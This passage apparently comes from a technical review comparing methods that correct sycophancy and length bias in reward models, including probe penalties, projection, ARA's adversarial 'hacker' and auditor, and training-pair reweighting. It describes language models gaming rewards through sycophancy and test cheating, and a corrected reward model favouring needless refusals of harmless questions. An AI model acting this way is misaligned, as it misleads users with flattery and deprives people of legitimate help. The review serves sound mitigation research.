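Fein and colleagues tried to reduce sycophancy with the same kind of linear correction that worked for length, which removes a direction from the hidden state. The correction could not reduce agreement with users who were wrong without also reducing agreement with users who were right or causing other problems. They conclude that agreement overlaps with useful signals in the hidden state.

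An example shows how such an overlap does harm. Suppose a reward model adds 1 point for a correct answer and 1.5 for agreeing with the user. When the user is wrong, agreeing scores 1.5 and correcting them scores 1. When the user is right, agreeing scores 2.5 and contradicting them scores 0. If the hidden state stored agreement separately from correctness, removing agreement would leave the correct answer 1 point ahead in both cases.

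Now suppose the estimated direction is (0.28, 0.96), where the first number stands for correctness and the second for agreement. Projection changes the reward for correctness from 1 to 0.52 and the reward for agreement from 1.5 to −0.15. The correction now beats the agreeing reply by 0.67 points when the user is wrong. But when the user is right, the correct answer's lead shrinks from 2.5 points to 0.37, so a small error elsewhere in the score can reverse it.

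The filter on the questions makes this explanation more plausible, because each reward model had already ranked the correct answer first. If projection had removed only the effect of the user's suggestion, the model should have gone back to that answer. Its agreement with correct users fell instead, which suggests that projection also removed something the model used to recognise correct answers.

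### A probe that looks for mistaken agreement

Papadatos and Freedman (2024), in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, also used the reward model's hidden state, but they subtracted a penalty from the score instead of removing a direction. They trained a linear classifier, called a probe, to output a sycophancy score S(x, y), which is positive for sycophantic replies and negative for others. The corrected reward is

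r'(x, y) = r(x, y) − λ · S(x, y).

The probe's labels matter more than the formula. A probe trained only on opinion questions gave any agreement a positive score. Papadatos and Freedman therefore added questions in which the user describes a film review as positive or negative, and labelled a reply as sycophantic only if the user and the reply were both wrong.

A linear probe can learn this rule by adding a point for agreement and subtracting a point for correctness. Agreeing with a wrong user then scores 1, agreeing with a correct user scores 0, and correcting a wrong user scores −1. In principle, the probe can avoid penalising correct agreement if the hidden state represents which answers are correct.

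The training set had only about 400 examples, including open-ended questions and comments on poems. The best probe classified 94% of held-out examples correctly and also gave higher scores to sycophantic answers on political questions that were not in its training data.

To choose λ, Papadatos and Freedman generated 32 comments on each of a set of poems and measured how much the reward and the sycophancy score S varied between comments on the same poem. They set λ so that the typical spread of λS was 0.75 times the spread of the reward. If the reward's standard deviation is 2 points, a comment that is one standard deviation more sycophantic loses 1.5 points.

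A test of the correction used best-of-N sampling on 300 poems from the feedback task in SycophancyEval. GPT-4 judged whether the comment on each poem was more positive when the user stated an opinion of it than when the request was neutral. The sycophancy gap was how often this happened when the user said they liked the poem, minus how often it happened when they said they disliked it. With UltraRM, a 13-billion-parameter reward model, the gap grew with N under the original reward and shrank under the corrected one. With the smaller Starling-RM, the gap already shrank as N grew under the original reward, and the correction made it shrink faster.

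These results are stronger evidence that the policy's tone became steadier than that its judgement improved. In the poem examples used to train the probe, the sycophantic comment agreed with the user's opinion and the other comment was neutral. The probe could therefore have learned to penalise any strong opinion about a poem. A policy that gave the same bland comment on every poem would have no gap, even if some poems deserved praise.

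### When sycophancy is a planted phrase

Two of the training methods described earlier, the causal reward model and DIR, were also tested on sycophancy. Both experiments insert the sentence "Yes, you are right." into the preference data. A text search can find this sentence, so the problem becomes much more like correcting for length.

To test the causal reward model, Wang and colleagues used the data described earlier, in which 80% of preferred replies and 20% of rejected ones contain the sentence. The user's suggested answer was always correct. They trained reward models on these data and tuned a policy on each with PPO. They generated 50 replies to each test prompt and counted the prompts for which all 50 replies contained the sentence.

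| Reward model | Prompts on which all 50 replies contain the sentence |
|---|---|
| Standard | 92.67% |
| Causal, unconditional penalty | 62.64% |
| Causal, conditional penalty | 19.78% |

The drop is large and is an average over three PPO runs, so the penalty did weaken the link between the sentence and the reward. The conditional penalty probably did better because it fits how Wang and colleagues built the data. A reward model that scored only correctness would still give replies with the sentence higher scores on average, because 80% of them are the preferred reply. The unconditional penalty penalises that difference as if it were bias, but the conditional penalty does not.

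However, the measure exaggerates the change in the policy's behaviour. If a policy used the sentence in 96.8% of its replies, regardless of the prompt, all 50 replies would contain it for about 20% of prompts (0.968^50). The same calculation gives 99.8% of replies for the standard reward model. Real policies vary between prompts, so the true share of replies containing the sentence under the conditional penalty could be from about 20% to 98%. Wang and colleagues also give no figure for the policy before PPO. That policy had trained on preferred replies and tended to use the sentence by default.

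The larger problem is that the user was right in this experiment, so "Yes, you are right." was true and removing it made no reply more accurate. A policy could pass by dropping that sentence and still endorse every false claim in other words. To test for sycophancy, the experiment would have needed users who suggested wrong answers and a measure of whether the policy corrected them. It shows only that the method can suppress a known phrase that has become a spurious feature.

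Li and colleagues tested DIR on HelpSteer3, a general preference dataset. In 20%, 40% or 80% of training pairs, they added the sentence to one reply, and they varied how often that reply was the preferred one. They compared each reward model's accuracy on ordinary pairs with its accuracy when every rejected reply opened with the sentence. The table shows the results for the 80% setting. The first number in each cell is accuracy on ordinary pairs, and the second is accuracy when the rejected replies opened with the sentence.

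| How often the sentence was in the preferred reply | Standard | InfoRM | DIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 82.3% → 90.7% | 89.5% → 91.9% | 88.0% → 92.2% |
| 50% | 86.3% → 85.3% | 86.3% → 87.5% | 86.2% → 90.3% |
| 70% | 86.4% → 79.7% | 86.4% → 84.0% | 87.2% → 86.2% |

In the last row, the standard reward model learned to favour the sentence, and its accuracy fell by 6.7 points when the sentence was added to the rejected replies. DIR's accuracy fell by only 1 point. DIR usually had the highest accuracy, as Li and colleagues emphasise, but a reward model that ignored the sentence would have the same accuracy in both tests. In six of the nine settings, DIR became more accurate when the rejected reply contained the sentence, so it was penalising the sentence.

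Over all nine settings, adding the sentence changed accuracy by an average of 3.5 points for the standard reward model, 3.0 for DIR and 1.7 for InfoRM. InfoRM, which compresses the hidden state without naming any particular bias, did best by this measure. The differences are small enough that noise might explain some of them. Li and colleagues did not tune a policy in this experiment, and they could not compare DIR with the causal reward model because that model's code was not public.

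### The smallest correction that prevents amplification

Shapira and colleagues start from what the correction should achieve. Their condition for when reward training increases sycophancy also tells a developer how large a penalty would stop the increase. Among all policies that agree with a false belief no more often than the reference policy does, they look for the one closest to the ordinary optimum π_opt:

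minimise KL(π ‖ π_opt), subject to average of A(x, y) ≤ p.

As before, A is 1 if a reply endorses the false belief and 0 otherwise, and p is the reference policy's rate of agreement. When a constraint limits an average, the closest distribution multiplies the original one by an exponential factor:

π(y | x) ∝ π_opt(y | x) · exp(−λA(x, y) / β).

Since π_opt is already proportional to π_ref · exp(r/β), this is the optimal policy for the reward

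r'(x, y) = r(x, y) − λA(x, y).

The remaining step is to find λ. If m₁ is the average of exp(r/β) over the reference policy's agreeing replies and m₀ the average over its other replies, the new rate of agreement is

p · m₁ · e^(−λ/β) / [p · m₁ · e^(−λ/β) + (1 − p) · m₀].

This equals p when m₁ · e^(−λ/β) = m₀, which gives

λ = max(0, β · log(m₁/m₀)).

If the reward already favours corrections strongly enough, λ is zero and nothing changes. Otherwise, the penalty brings the rate of agreement back to exactly that of the reference policy. It does not change the relative odds of two corrections or of two agreeing replies, so the policy keeps what it learned about which of them is better.

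The right penalty can differ from the gap in average scores. In an earlier example, every agreeing reply scored 1, while 95% of corrections scored 0 and the other 5% scored 3. The average gap is 0.85 points, but with β = 1 the formula gives a penalty of 0.33. If the reference policy agrees half the time, subtracting the full 0.85 would lower agreement to 37%. With β = 0.5, the few high-scoring corrections are enough to make the policy favour correcting, so no penalty is needed.

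A separate λ for each prompt would take a lot of computation and might not carry over to new prompts. Shapira and colleagues therefore also derive a single penalty that holds agreement constant on average over all prompts with a false belief. With this penalty, the policy can still agree too often on some prompts and too rarely on others. Suppose the reward is 0.10 points higher for agreement on half of the prompts and 0.05 points higher for correction on the rest, with β = 0.1 and a reference policy that agrees half of the time. Without a penalty, agreement is 73% on the first half and 38% on the second. A shared penalty of 0.025 brings the average back to 50%, but agreement is still 68% on the first half and falls to 32% on the second.

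The formula also assumes that the training system can identify false beliefs and detect agreement with them. If the system misclassifies a true belief as false, the penalty discourages a correct reply. Shapira and colleagues warn that neutrality is hard to distinguish from soft endorsement, and that a policy may learn to exploit a detector's systematic errors.

They did not train a policy with their correction. They cite Papadatos and Freedman as evidence that subtracting an agreement signal works, but that experiment set λ from the spread of scores and applied its penalty to poems, where no belief was true or false. It is not yet known whether the minimal penalty preserves more of the benefits of reward training than a cruder one.

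### Weights that a developer can read

A conventional reward model does not reveal how much it rewards agreement. Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026), in *From Constitutions to Control*, replace it with a weighted sum of scores on named criteria:

r(x, y) = w₁s₁(x, y) + w₂s₂(x, y) + … + w_k s_k(x, y).

Gaebler and colleagues derived 329 criteria from Claude's constitution, Anthropic's document on how its models should behave, and used 89 of them in their experiments. Three language models (Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 14B and GPT-OSS 20B) each scored candidate replies on the criteria. Each model also ranked the replies using the constitution as a guide, and the researchers fitted the weights to those rankings.

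The constitution explicitly discourages sycophancy, but the weight on sycophancy was still positive for Gemma's labels. It was near zero for Qwen and negative for GPT-OSS. The weight is a statistical association, so sycophantic replies might also have had some other quality that Gemma favoured and the criteria did not measure. Either way, training on that reward would have encouraged sycophancy, and a developer could see this before tuning a policy.

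Gaebler and colleagues first scored sycophancy by looking for features such as praise. Since praise can be deserved, they replaced this rule with a comparison. The grader obtains a new reply to the same prompt with signs of the user's opinion removed, then checks whether the model's judgement has changed. This needs no answer key, so it can be used for poems and other matters of taste. Its drawback on factual questions is that changing an answer is not always a mistake, since the user's opinion may be good evidence.

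Once the weight is visible, a developer can replace it with a penalty. Gaebler and colleagues used the modified reward to pick the best reply from a fixed set for each prompt, then fine-tuned the model on those replies. They then asked the model to rate the same text on a five-point scale, once after the user said they liked it and once after the user said they disliked it. Larger penalties substantially reduced the difference between the two ratings in all three models tested. The effect carried over from poems and maths solutions to arguments, which were not in the training data.

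Some difference remained even with strong penalties. Gaebler and colleagues attribute part of it to grading errors, because a large penalty still favours a sycophantic reply that the grader wrongly scores as low in sycophancy. The test also has the same flaw as the one for poem comments: a model that rated every text 3 out of 5 would show no difference.

They also fitted a version with sign constraints, which prevent desirable behaviours from having negative weights and undesirable ones from having positive weights. Within these constraints, the labels can still determine how much each behaviour matters. If the ordinary fit would give sycophancy a positive weight, the constrained fit will usually set it to zero. A zero weight removes the incentive for sycophancy but does not penalise it, so it does little to reduce sycophancy the policy already had. The constrained reward gave qualitatively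 similar results in the steering experiments.

Choosing from a fixed set of replies optimises the reward much less strongly than reinforcement learning does. Gaebler and colleagues note that a policy under stronger optimisation might exploit the graders or shift to behaviours that the criteria don't cover.

### Rewarding answers that are surprisingly common

A developer can replace a reward learned from human preferences instead of correcting it. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy, 2026) uses a reward based on the Bayesian Truth Serum, a scoring rule designed to encourage honest survey answers. This reward requires neither preference labels nor correct answers.

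For each true-or-false question, the policy writes 64 replies while the user presses for one answer. Every reply gives an answer and a prediction of how many people would say "true". The reward for a reply with answer a is

log(share of replies giving a / average predicted share for a) − prediction error,

where the average is a geometric mean and the prediction error is the KL divergence between the actual answers and the reply's own prediction. Suppose 70% of replies say "true" but every reply predicted 60%. Answering "true" earns log(0.7/0.6), or 0.15, and answering "false" earns log(0.3/0.4), or −0.29, before the prediction error.

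The theory treats each reply as a person with a private belief. People tend to use their own belief as evidence of what others think, so those who believe "false" underestimate how many will say "true", and the average prediction falls below the actual share of "true" answers. Honest answers therefore tend to be more common than predicted. A reply that merely repeats the user's claim reveals no belief, and Mytsyk and colleagues prove that it receives a lower reward on average when the group is large enough.

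They do not prove that training on this reward makes a policy less sycophantic. A policy that always reported the opposite of its belief would get the same reward as an honest one, and a policy that always gave the same answer with full confidence would receive no signal to change. In two of their runs, one of which had no reward for accurate predictions, the policy collapsed to a single answer.

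In the main experiment, pressure from the user changed SmolLM3-3B's answer on 23% of questions before training and 4% afterwards, while accuracy under pressure rose from 80% to 93%. The test had only 100 questions and one training run, but a 13-point gain is unlikely to be due to chance in the choice of questions. The method performed about as well as fine-tuning on synthetic data with known answers, but needed much more compute.

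The reward does not depend on the correct answer, so it cannot correct a mistake that the policy makes consistently and for reasons other than sycophancy. Mytsyk and colleagues also tested only questions with fixed answer options, so their results don't show whether the method would help with advice or feedback.

### Letting other people veto a reply

Personal advice often has no correct answer, but it usually affects someone besides the user. In *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization*, by Hatgis-Kessell, Cheng and colleagues (2026), a language model identifies three people with a stake in the situation and simulates whether each of them, and the user, would accept or veto each of ten candidate replies. In each training pair, the preferred reply is one that everyone accepts and the other is one that someone vetoes. The policy is trained on these pairs with a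 variant of DPO.

The main tests use questions and statements from datasets on social sycophancy, including posts from a forum whose members judge who was at fault in a conflict.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Gap from the human endorsement rate on general advice | 17.8 points | 8.0 points |
| Endorsement of stated plans to cause harm | 34.4% | 3.4% |
| Clearing a poster whom the forum judged to be at fault | 75.0% | 34.1% |
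| Clearing both sides when each tells the story | 62.9% | 26.6% |

The two endorsement measures count only replies that explicitly endorse or criticise the user's action. When users stated a plan to cause harm, Qwen3-8B did one or the other in 15.7% of replies before training and 85.5% afterwards. The low endorsement rate therefore came with much more explicit criticism and did not result from avoiding the question.

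A policy trained to be neutral took an explicit position in only 0.6% of its replies to the same statements, but it accepted the user's framing and validated the user's feelings more often than the policy trained with vetoes. When a user admitted to cheating on a girlfriend, it called the user's feelings valid and did not address the cheating. Training a policy to take no side can therefore remove open endorsement but leave much of the sycophancy.

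On the forum posts, the veto method blamed users who were not at fault more often than the prompting methods did, possibly because someone who lost out in a conflict might veto any reply that supports the user, even when the user was right. However, when both sides told the same story, the trained policy blamed both about as often as it cleared both, so its errors on that test were not biased towards criticism.

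## How do the methods compare, and what does correction cost?

Most of the results so far come from researchers who tested their own method against an uncorrected reward model and perhaps one or two rivals. They used different reward models, policies and tests, so a 5-point gain in one paper may be a bigger improvement than a 10-point gain in another. Three studies from 2026 test several corrections side by side, and a fourth repeats two published corrections under the same conditions.

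### What a fair comparison needs

Inventors often tune a new method more carefully than its baselines. Suppose a new method is no better than the baseline, but its inventors try 20 settings and measure each on 805 prompts. A win rate near 50% has a standard error of about 1.8 points. If the errors are independent, the best of the 20 settings will score about 3.3 points too high by luck, while a baseline run once has no such advantage. Trying equally many settings of each method, and measuring the chosen ones on fresh prompts, removes this advantage. Giving every method the same settings does not remove it, because those settings may suit some methods better than others. This may be why SimPO did badly with the Tulu model.

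A fair comparison also requires the methods to push the policy equally hard, because a correction can change the scale of the reward as well as its bias. If a correction merely halved every reward, answers would grow less, as they do with a stronger KL penalty. It would seem to have partly removed the length bias, even though length would count for as much as before relative to everything else. Lamparth and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the scale of the reward before and after a correction. They also recommend testing with at least two reference policies from different model families, because a correction that helps with one may do harm with another.

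Answers of different lengths are hard to compare fairly, so Chen and colleagues, who developed ODIN, plotted each training run as a point, with mean answer length on the horizontal axis and the judge's score on the vertical axis. Varying the training settings gives a cloud of points for each method. One method is better than another at a given length if the upper edge of its cloud is higher there.

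Suppose method A scores 55% with answers averaging 200 tokens, and method B scores 58% with answers averaging 260. B's lead may come entirely from the extra 60 tokens. If another run of A averages 260 tokens and scores 60%, A is better at that length, and a developer who wants shorter answers can still choose the 200-token run.

The upper edge includes lucky runs as well as good ones, so it tends to be higher for a method with more runs. The length experiment on the causal reward model used a similar number of settings for both methods, which largely avoided this problem. Two policies with the same mean length can also distribute that length differently across answers. For example, one might pad simple answers and cut difficult ones short.

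A similar plot for sycophancy could show agreement with incorrect users on the horizontal axis and agreement with correct users on the vertical axis. A policy that only disagreed more often with everyone would move left and down, while one that got better at telling when users are wrong would move left without moving down.

Repeated training runs matter because chance alone can produce large differences. In experiments by Wang, Donoway and Murfet, one accuracy figure had a standard deviation of 8.9 points across five runs with different random seeds. Even with a more typical standard deviation of 2.5 points, the difference between two runs has a standard deviation of 3.5 points.

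Finally, when a study uses only one judge model, that model's biases can decide the ranking. A judge that scores long answers higher favours the methods that correct least, while one that scores bluntness as honesty favours those that shorten answers most. Using judges from different developers and checking them against some human ratings makes this less likely. None of the four 2026 studies meets all of these conditions.

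### A trained detector against seven baselines

Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) ran the broadest of these comparisons in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, covering sycophancy, length and cheating on programming tests. Their method, ARA, trains two networks against a fixed reward model. One is a policy called the hacker, which learns to earn a high reward without being detected. The other is a classifier called the auditor, which uses the reward model's hidden state to estimate the probability A that an answer is genuine.

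Preferred answers from the preference data serve as genuine examples. To find exploits among the hacker's answers, Beigi and colleagues give each one the score

S = (1 − C) · G.

G is the reward for the hacker's answer minus the reward for the preferred answer, divided by the gap between the rewards for the preferred and rejected answers. If the rejected answer scores 1, the preferred answer 3 and the hacker's answer 5, G is 1. C is close to 1 if, in the hidden state, the hacker's answer differs from the rejected answer in the same direction as the preferred answer does. With G at 1 and C at 0.2, S is 0.8, which marks the hacker's answer as a likely exploit.

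Once the auditor has finished training, a fresh policy learns from the reward

r'(x, y) = r(x, y) · A^γ,

where γ sets the severity. With the chosen values of γ, genuine answers kept 79% to 82% of their reward and exploits kept 5% to 7%. The formula works as intended only when rewards are positive, since shrinking a negative reward towards zero raises it.

The table gives results for Llama 3.1 8B. Sycophancy is measured on SycophancyEval questions in which the user disputes a correct answer. The sycophancy and length figures come from separately trained policies.

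| Training | Sycophancy | Helpfulness | Helpfulness of a random mix | Mean tokens | Win rate in length test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reward tuning | 34.1% | 44.8 | | 142 | |
| PPO | 67.6% | 79.2 | | 341 | 56.2% |
| PPO with KL penalty | 53.8% | 70.1 | 65.0 | 261 | 57.6% |
| Ensemble | 49.8% | 66.9 | 60.9 | 219 | 58.8% |
| ODIN | 48.4% | 67.2 | 59.5 | 192 | 62.4% |
| Adv-RM | 47.6% | 72.8 | 58.7 | 198 | 62.7% |
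| InfoRM | 43.7% | 65.2 | 54.7 | 206 | 60.8% |
| Retrained reward model | 43.1% | 70.4 | 54.0 | 184 | 61.3% |
| ARA | 36.4% | 78.6 | 47.2 | 157 | 67.2% |

Adv-RM retrains the reward model on answers that make an ensemble disagree. The "retrained reward model" baseline uses the hacker's answers instead.

The six corrected baselines reduced sycophancy, but they also reduced helpfulness, so part of the improvement might come from weaker tuning. As a check, the fourth column gives the helpfulness of a hypothetical system that answers a random share of prompts with the untuned model and the rest with the PPO policy, with the share chosen to match each method's sycophancy. If both measures are averages over prompts, this system's scores lie on a straight line between those of the two models. The six baselines score 5 to 16 points higher on helpfulness than this system, so they do more than weaken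 the tuning. ARA scores 31 points higher.

ODIN reduced sycophancy by 19 points, which is surprising because its loss separates out only length. Length and sycophancy may be linked inside the reward model. ODIN's reward may also have changed the policy less overall, which would fit the 12-point drop in helpfulness. Comparing the policies at equal KL divergence would help distinguish these explanations.

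The most informative comparison is between ARA and the retrained reward model, because both use the hacker's answers. Retraining the reward model on those answers reduced sycophancy to 43.1%, while training an auditor on them reduced it to 36.4%. The auditor therefore seems to reduce sycophancy beyond what the extra data achieves alone.

In the length test, GPT-4o compared each policy's answers with the untuned model's. ARA won most often, even though its answers were the shortest among the tuned policies. Any preference GPT-4o has for longer answers would have worked against ARA, which makes the result more convincing.

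The size of ARA's lead is less certain than its direction. ARA had the best trade-off for all three policies on all three tasks. But Beigi and colleagues give detailed settings for ARA and none for the baselines, and they report the KL penalty at only one strength. They also chose some of ARA's settings using the same measures that they report. They used three random seeds but give no spread in the main results, and the win rates come from a single judge. The sycophancy test would also give a perfect score to a policy that never changed an answer, even if it refused to correct its own mistakes.

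### Whether one detector can catch both biases

Beigi and colleagues also tested whether an auditor trained on one kind of exploit recognises another. Their measure was the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that the auditor ranks a random genuine answer above a random exploit. Guessing gives 0.5. Auditors trained and tested on the same kind of exploit scored 0.82 for sycophancy and 0.79 for length. Those trained on one of these and tested on the other still scored 0.75 to 0.77. Scores fell to between 0.55 and 0.62 when auditors were trained on programming exploits and tested on sycophancy or length, or the reverse.

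Each auditor also reduced the exploit it was not trained on. An auditor trained only on length reduced sycophancy from 72.4% to 42.1%, nearly as low as the 38.4% reached with a sycophancy auditor. An auditor trained only on sycophancy cut the mean length from 347 to 178 tokens, compared with 162 for a length auditor. Beigi and colleagues conclude that sycophancy and length exploits lie close together in the reward model's hidden state, so one auditor could cover both.

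Some of this transfer may come from the auditor learning to recognise the hacker's writing style. The hacker wrote the exploits, whereas the genuine answers came from the preference data. This style would carry over between conversational tasks, but less well to code. Testing the auditor on good answers written by the hacker would show how much of the transfer depends on style.

Exploits can also spread between tasks whose hidden states look different. A reward-hacking model trained only on programming problems became more sycophantic, with its sycophancy rising from 36.2% to 58.7%, even though a single auditor had difficulty detecting both kinds of exploit. A developer who fixes the reward only for conversation could therefore still get a more sycophantic policy from flawed rewards on other tasks.

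### Choosing the correction for each dataset

BiasReducer, the method that Liu and colleagues developed, edits the final layer of a finished reward model. It covers seven features, including length, formatting, confidence and sycophancy, and works in four steps:

1. A small encoder learns one number z for each feature from the reward model's hidden states. It trains on natural differences between answers and on rewrites that deliberately change a feature, such as a longer version of the same answer.
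2. For each feature, the method finds the direction C in which the hidden state h varies with z, so C = Cov(h, z).
3. It changes the final layer's weights w to w − λ · (w · C / C · C) · C. It picks the λ that changes the scores most without lowering accuracy on held-out preference pairs by more than 2 points.
4. Given a new dataset, it ranks the features by how strongly the scores depend on them and by how much each edit would change the scores. It then applies the top edit, or up to four.

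The third step is closely related to the projection that Fein and colleagues used. Removing a direction from the final layer's weights gives the same scores as removing it from the hidden state, so the two methods differ mainly in how they find the direction and choose the strength.

The strength λ matters because the covariance between the edited score and z is (1 − λ) times the original covariance. It is zero at λ = 1, and at λ = 1.5 it is half as strong and has the opposite sign. Liu and colleagues allow values up to 2, and their procedure selected 1.5 for the length edit when it adapted one reward model to Arena-StyleConflict. Like RM-Bench's hard split, that test cannot detect overcorrection, because a reward model that always chose the shorter answer would score 100%.

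Liu and colleagues compared BiasReducer with two ways of further fine-tuning the reward model. One follows RRM, the data augmentation method mentioned earlier, and the other uses rewritten answers. The figures are accuracies averaged over five reward models.

| Correction | RM-Bench, hard split | Arena-StyleConflict | JudgeBiasBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.5% | 32.8% | 67.0% |
| Fine-tuning based on RRM | 56.8% | 37.6% | 71.6% |
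| Fine-tuning on rewrites | 54.5% | 37.0% | 70.5% |
| One edit, the same for every test | 59.1% | 42.9% | 68.0% |
| One edit, chosen for each test | 58.7% | 48.5% | 73.0% |
| Up to four edits, chosen for each test | 60.8% | 50.8% | 73.9% |

BiasReducer has an advantage over the fine-tuning baselines because it uses the test's answers to select its edits, although it has no access to which answers are preferred. For JudgeBiasBench, it selects edits separately for each of seven subsets. The row with the same edit for every test is a fairer comparison, since Liu and colleagues chose that edit using only the original preference data. That edit still beats both kinds of fine-tuning on the first two tests, but not on JudgeBiasBench.

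A developer may well have unlabelled answers from the intended use. On JudgeBiasBench, 100 pairs from a subset led to the same top edit as the full set 89% of the time. The advantage is therefore realistic for deployment, but it makes the table a poor guide to which method corrects a reward model better in general.

### Reweighting the training pairs

Wang, Donoway and Murfet change how much each preference pair counts. They sample many slightly altered copies of a trained reward model. If the copies with a low loss on a particular training pair also tend to have a low loss on RM-Bench's hard split, giving that pair more weight should improve performance on the hard split. The covariance between the two losses measures this effect, known as a susceptibility.

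They estimated the susceptibilities of 74,508 pairs, then solved for the smallest change in the pairs' weights that should raise the loss on the easy split and lower it on the hard split. They wanted to raise the easy loss because part of the reward model's success on that split comes from style. Finally, they trained a new reward model on the weighted pairs, swapping the labels of the 5.3% whose weights came out negative.

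The simpler version has three targets, one for each split of RM-Bench. A finer version has fifteen, with separate targets for chat, code, maths and two kinds of safety question. Wang, Donoway and Murfet also tried a length-only baseline, in which a pair's weight depends on the difference in word count between its two answers.

| Training | Runs | Easy | Normal | Hard | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
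| Standard | 5 | 87.6% | 70.6% | 42.4% | 77.4% |
| Three targets | 5 | 73.6% | 69.1% | 56.6% | 76.0% |
| Fifteen targets | 5 | 82.0% | 71.2% | 52.6% | 73.1% |
| Standard | 1 | 87.6% | 70.0% | 42.0% | 74.0% |
| Three targets | 1 | 74.0% | 68.7% | 54.3% | 72.5% |
| Length only | 1 | 46.3% | 66.7% | 72.0% | 64.6% |

With length-only weights, the reward model did 26 points better on the hard split than on the easy one, so it now preferred plainer answers. Wang, Donoway and Murfet note that they did not tune this baseline's strength. They set it by scaling up the part of their own weights that tracked length, which made the baseline far too strong.

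A rough calculation suggests how a weaker length-only correction might have performed. In the single runs, the gap between the easy and hard splits was 46 points with standard training, 20 with three targets and −26 with length-only weights. If the effects grew in proportion to strength, a length-only correction at 36% strength would also have had a gap of 20 points. It would have scored 68.8% on the normal split, about the same as the three-target version, and 70.6% on RewardBench 2, about 2 points below the three-target version's 72.5%. That difference would be smaller if the damage from length-only weights grows faster than their strength.

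The single-run results also can't safely be compared with the five-run averages. Standard training scored 74.0% on RewardBench 2 in the single run, but averaged 77.4% over five runs, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. Something besides chance probably caused the gap.

RM-Bench and RewardBench 2 are not independent tests of this method either, because RM-Bench supplied the targets for the weights and the researchers consulted RewardBench 2 when choosing their settings. They also compare their 14.2-point gain on the hard split with the 10.3 points reported for SteerRM, which suppresses formatting features inside an already trained reward model. That comparison is not direct, because the two results come from different reward models.

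Estimating the susceptibilities took about 2,000 hours on Nvidia B200 processors, before any retraining. The resulting weights can be reused for other models, so the estimation need not be repeated for each one. Weights computed for the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model raised accuracy on the hard split by 16.0 points for the 2-billion version and 13.6 for the 27-billion one, but by only 2.8 for Llama 3.1 8B.

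### Calibration under best-of-64 selection

Lamparth and colleagues retested Huang and colleagues' calibration curve and Fein and colleagues' projection. They applied each method to five reward models and used best-of-64 sampling to see which answers received the highest corrected scores.

On AlpacaEval, calibration reduced the mean absolute pooled correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037, but the mean absolute within-prompt correlation rose slightly, from 0.103 to 0.116. After calibration, all four newer reward models tended to score shorter answers to the same prompt higher, and three of them had a stronger within-prompt correlation than before.

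After correction, all five reward models favoured longer answers on grade-school maths problems, and for the four newer models the correlation with length was again stronger than before correction. The direction of the remaining bias therefore depended on the prompts, which a pooled figure could not show.

Correction had mixed effects on quality. Length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval fell below the uncorrected baseline in two cases and rose above it in two others, and accuracy on the maths problems fell by 3.6 points in one case. Two of the declines were larger than the margin Lamparth and colleagues allowed for noise.

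These results seem to conflict with the consistent gains that Huang and colleagues reported after DPO. The reward models may explain the difference. Those in the DPO experiments had made a Llama policy's answers longer, whereas several of the newer ones already penalised long answers.

Lamparth, Fein and Kochenderfer, who worked on the retest, also helped to develop the projection method, which competes with calibration. That doesn't invalidate the results, but an independent replication would be more convincing. The retest didn't uniformly favour projection, which improved the estimate of true reward for only four of the five reward models.

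### What the corrections cost

The table below gives the change from each baseline. An empty cell means that the study did not measure that outcome. Each study measures quality on a different scale, so the last column cannot be used to rank the methods.

| Correction | Baseline | Length or style | Sycophancy | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL penalty | PPO | 80 fewer tokens | 13.8 points lower | Helpfulness 9.1 points lower |
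| ODIN | PPO | 149 fewer tokens | 19.2 points lower | Helpfulness 12.0 points lower |
| ARA | PPO | 184 fewer tokens | 31.2 points lower | Helpfulness 0.6 points lower |
| BiasReducer, Qwen3-4B policy | Original reward model | 46 fewer words | 4 points lower | 0.24 higher on a 10-point scale |
| BiasReducer, Llama 3.2 3B policy | Original reward model | 27 fewer words | 8 points lower | 0.01 lower on a 10-point scale |
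| Reweighting, three targets | Standard training | Hard split 14.2 points higher | | RewardBench 2 1.4 points lower |
| Reweighting, fifteen targets | Standard training | Hard split 10.2 points higher | | RewardBench 2 4.3 points lower |
| Length-only reweighting | Standard training | Hard split 30.0 points higher | | RewardBench 2 9.4 points lower |
| Calibration, best-of-64 | Uncorrected scores | Within-prompt correlation 0.013 higher | | Mixed |

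BiasReducer can sometimes correct a reward model with little loss of answer quality. Liu and colleagues trained policies with GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that compares several answers to each prompt. With the original reward model, Qwen3-4B's answers grew from 274 to 331 words. With the edited one, they averaged 285 words and the judge rated them slightly higher, so most of the extra words had apparently not improved the answers. In best-of-256 sampling, the edited reward model also led to answers that were 37 to 42 words shorter, with almost no change in quality.

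The evidence on sycophancy is much weaker. Liu and colleagues tested 100 prompts, and the judge found only 3 to 11 sycophantic replies from each policy, so a fall from 8 to 4 could easily be chance. These policy tests didn't include any of the rival corrections, so they don't show whether fine-tuning the reward model would have worked as well.

The side effects grow when developers push a correction further. In ARA, a larger reward for evading the auditor makes the hacker better at avoiding detection and the auditor stricter. Doubling the weight of that reward from the default reduced sycophancy from 36.4% to 34.9%, but lowered helpfulness from 78.6 to 73.9.

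Even at its default settings, ARA changes how the policy learns from genuine answers. In the sycophancy task, the rank correlation between the original and adjusted rewards for these answers was only 0.58. The auditor lowered the rewards of some genuine answers much more than others, which could teach the policy to avoid a style that only resembles an exploit.

Lamparth and colleagues distinguish two causes of overcorrection. The correction may be too strong, in which case weakening it can fix the problem. It may also remove something that carries information about quality, and changing its strength usually doesn't fix that.

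Wang, Donoway and Murfet found an example of lost information in their three-target version. RM-Bench includes harmless questions that sound alarming, such as how to kill an enemy in a video game, for which the right response is a helpful answer and the wrong one is a refusal. When the helpful answer also had the richer style, the reward model chose it 96.3% of the time after standard training, but only 52.2% of the time after reweighting. The reweighting was meant to reduce length bias, but it made the reward model much more favourable to needless refusals.

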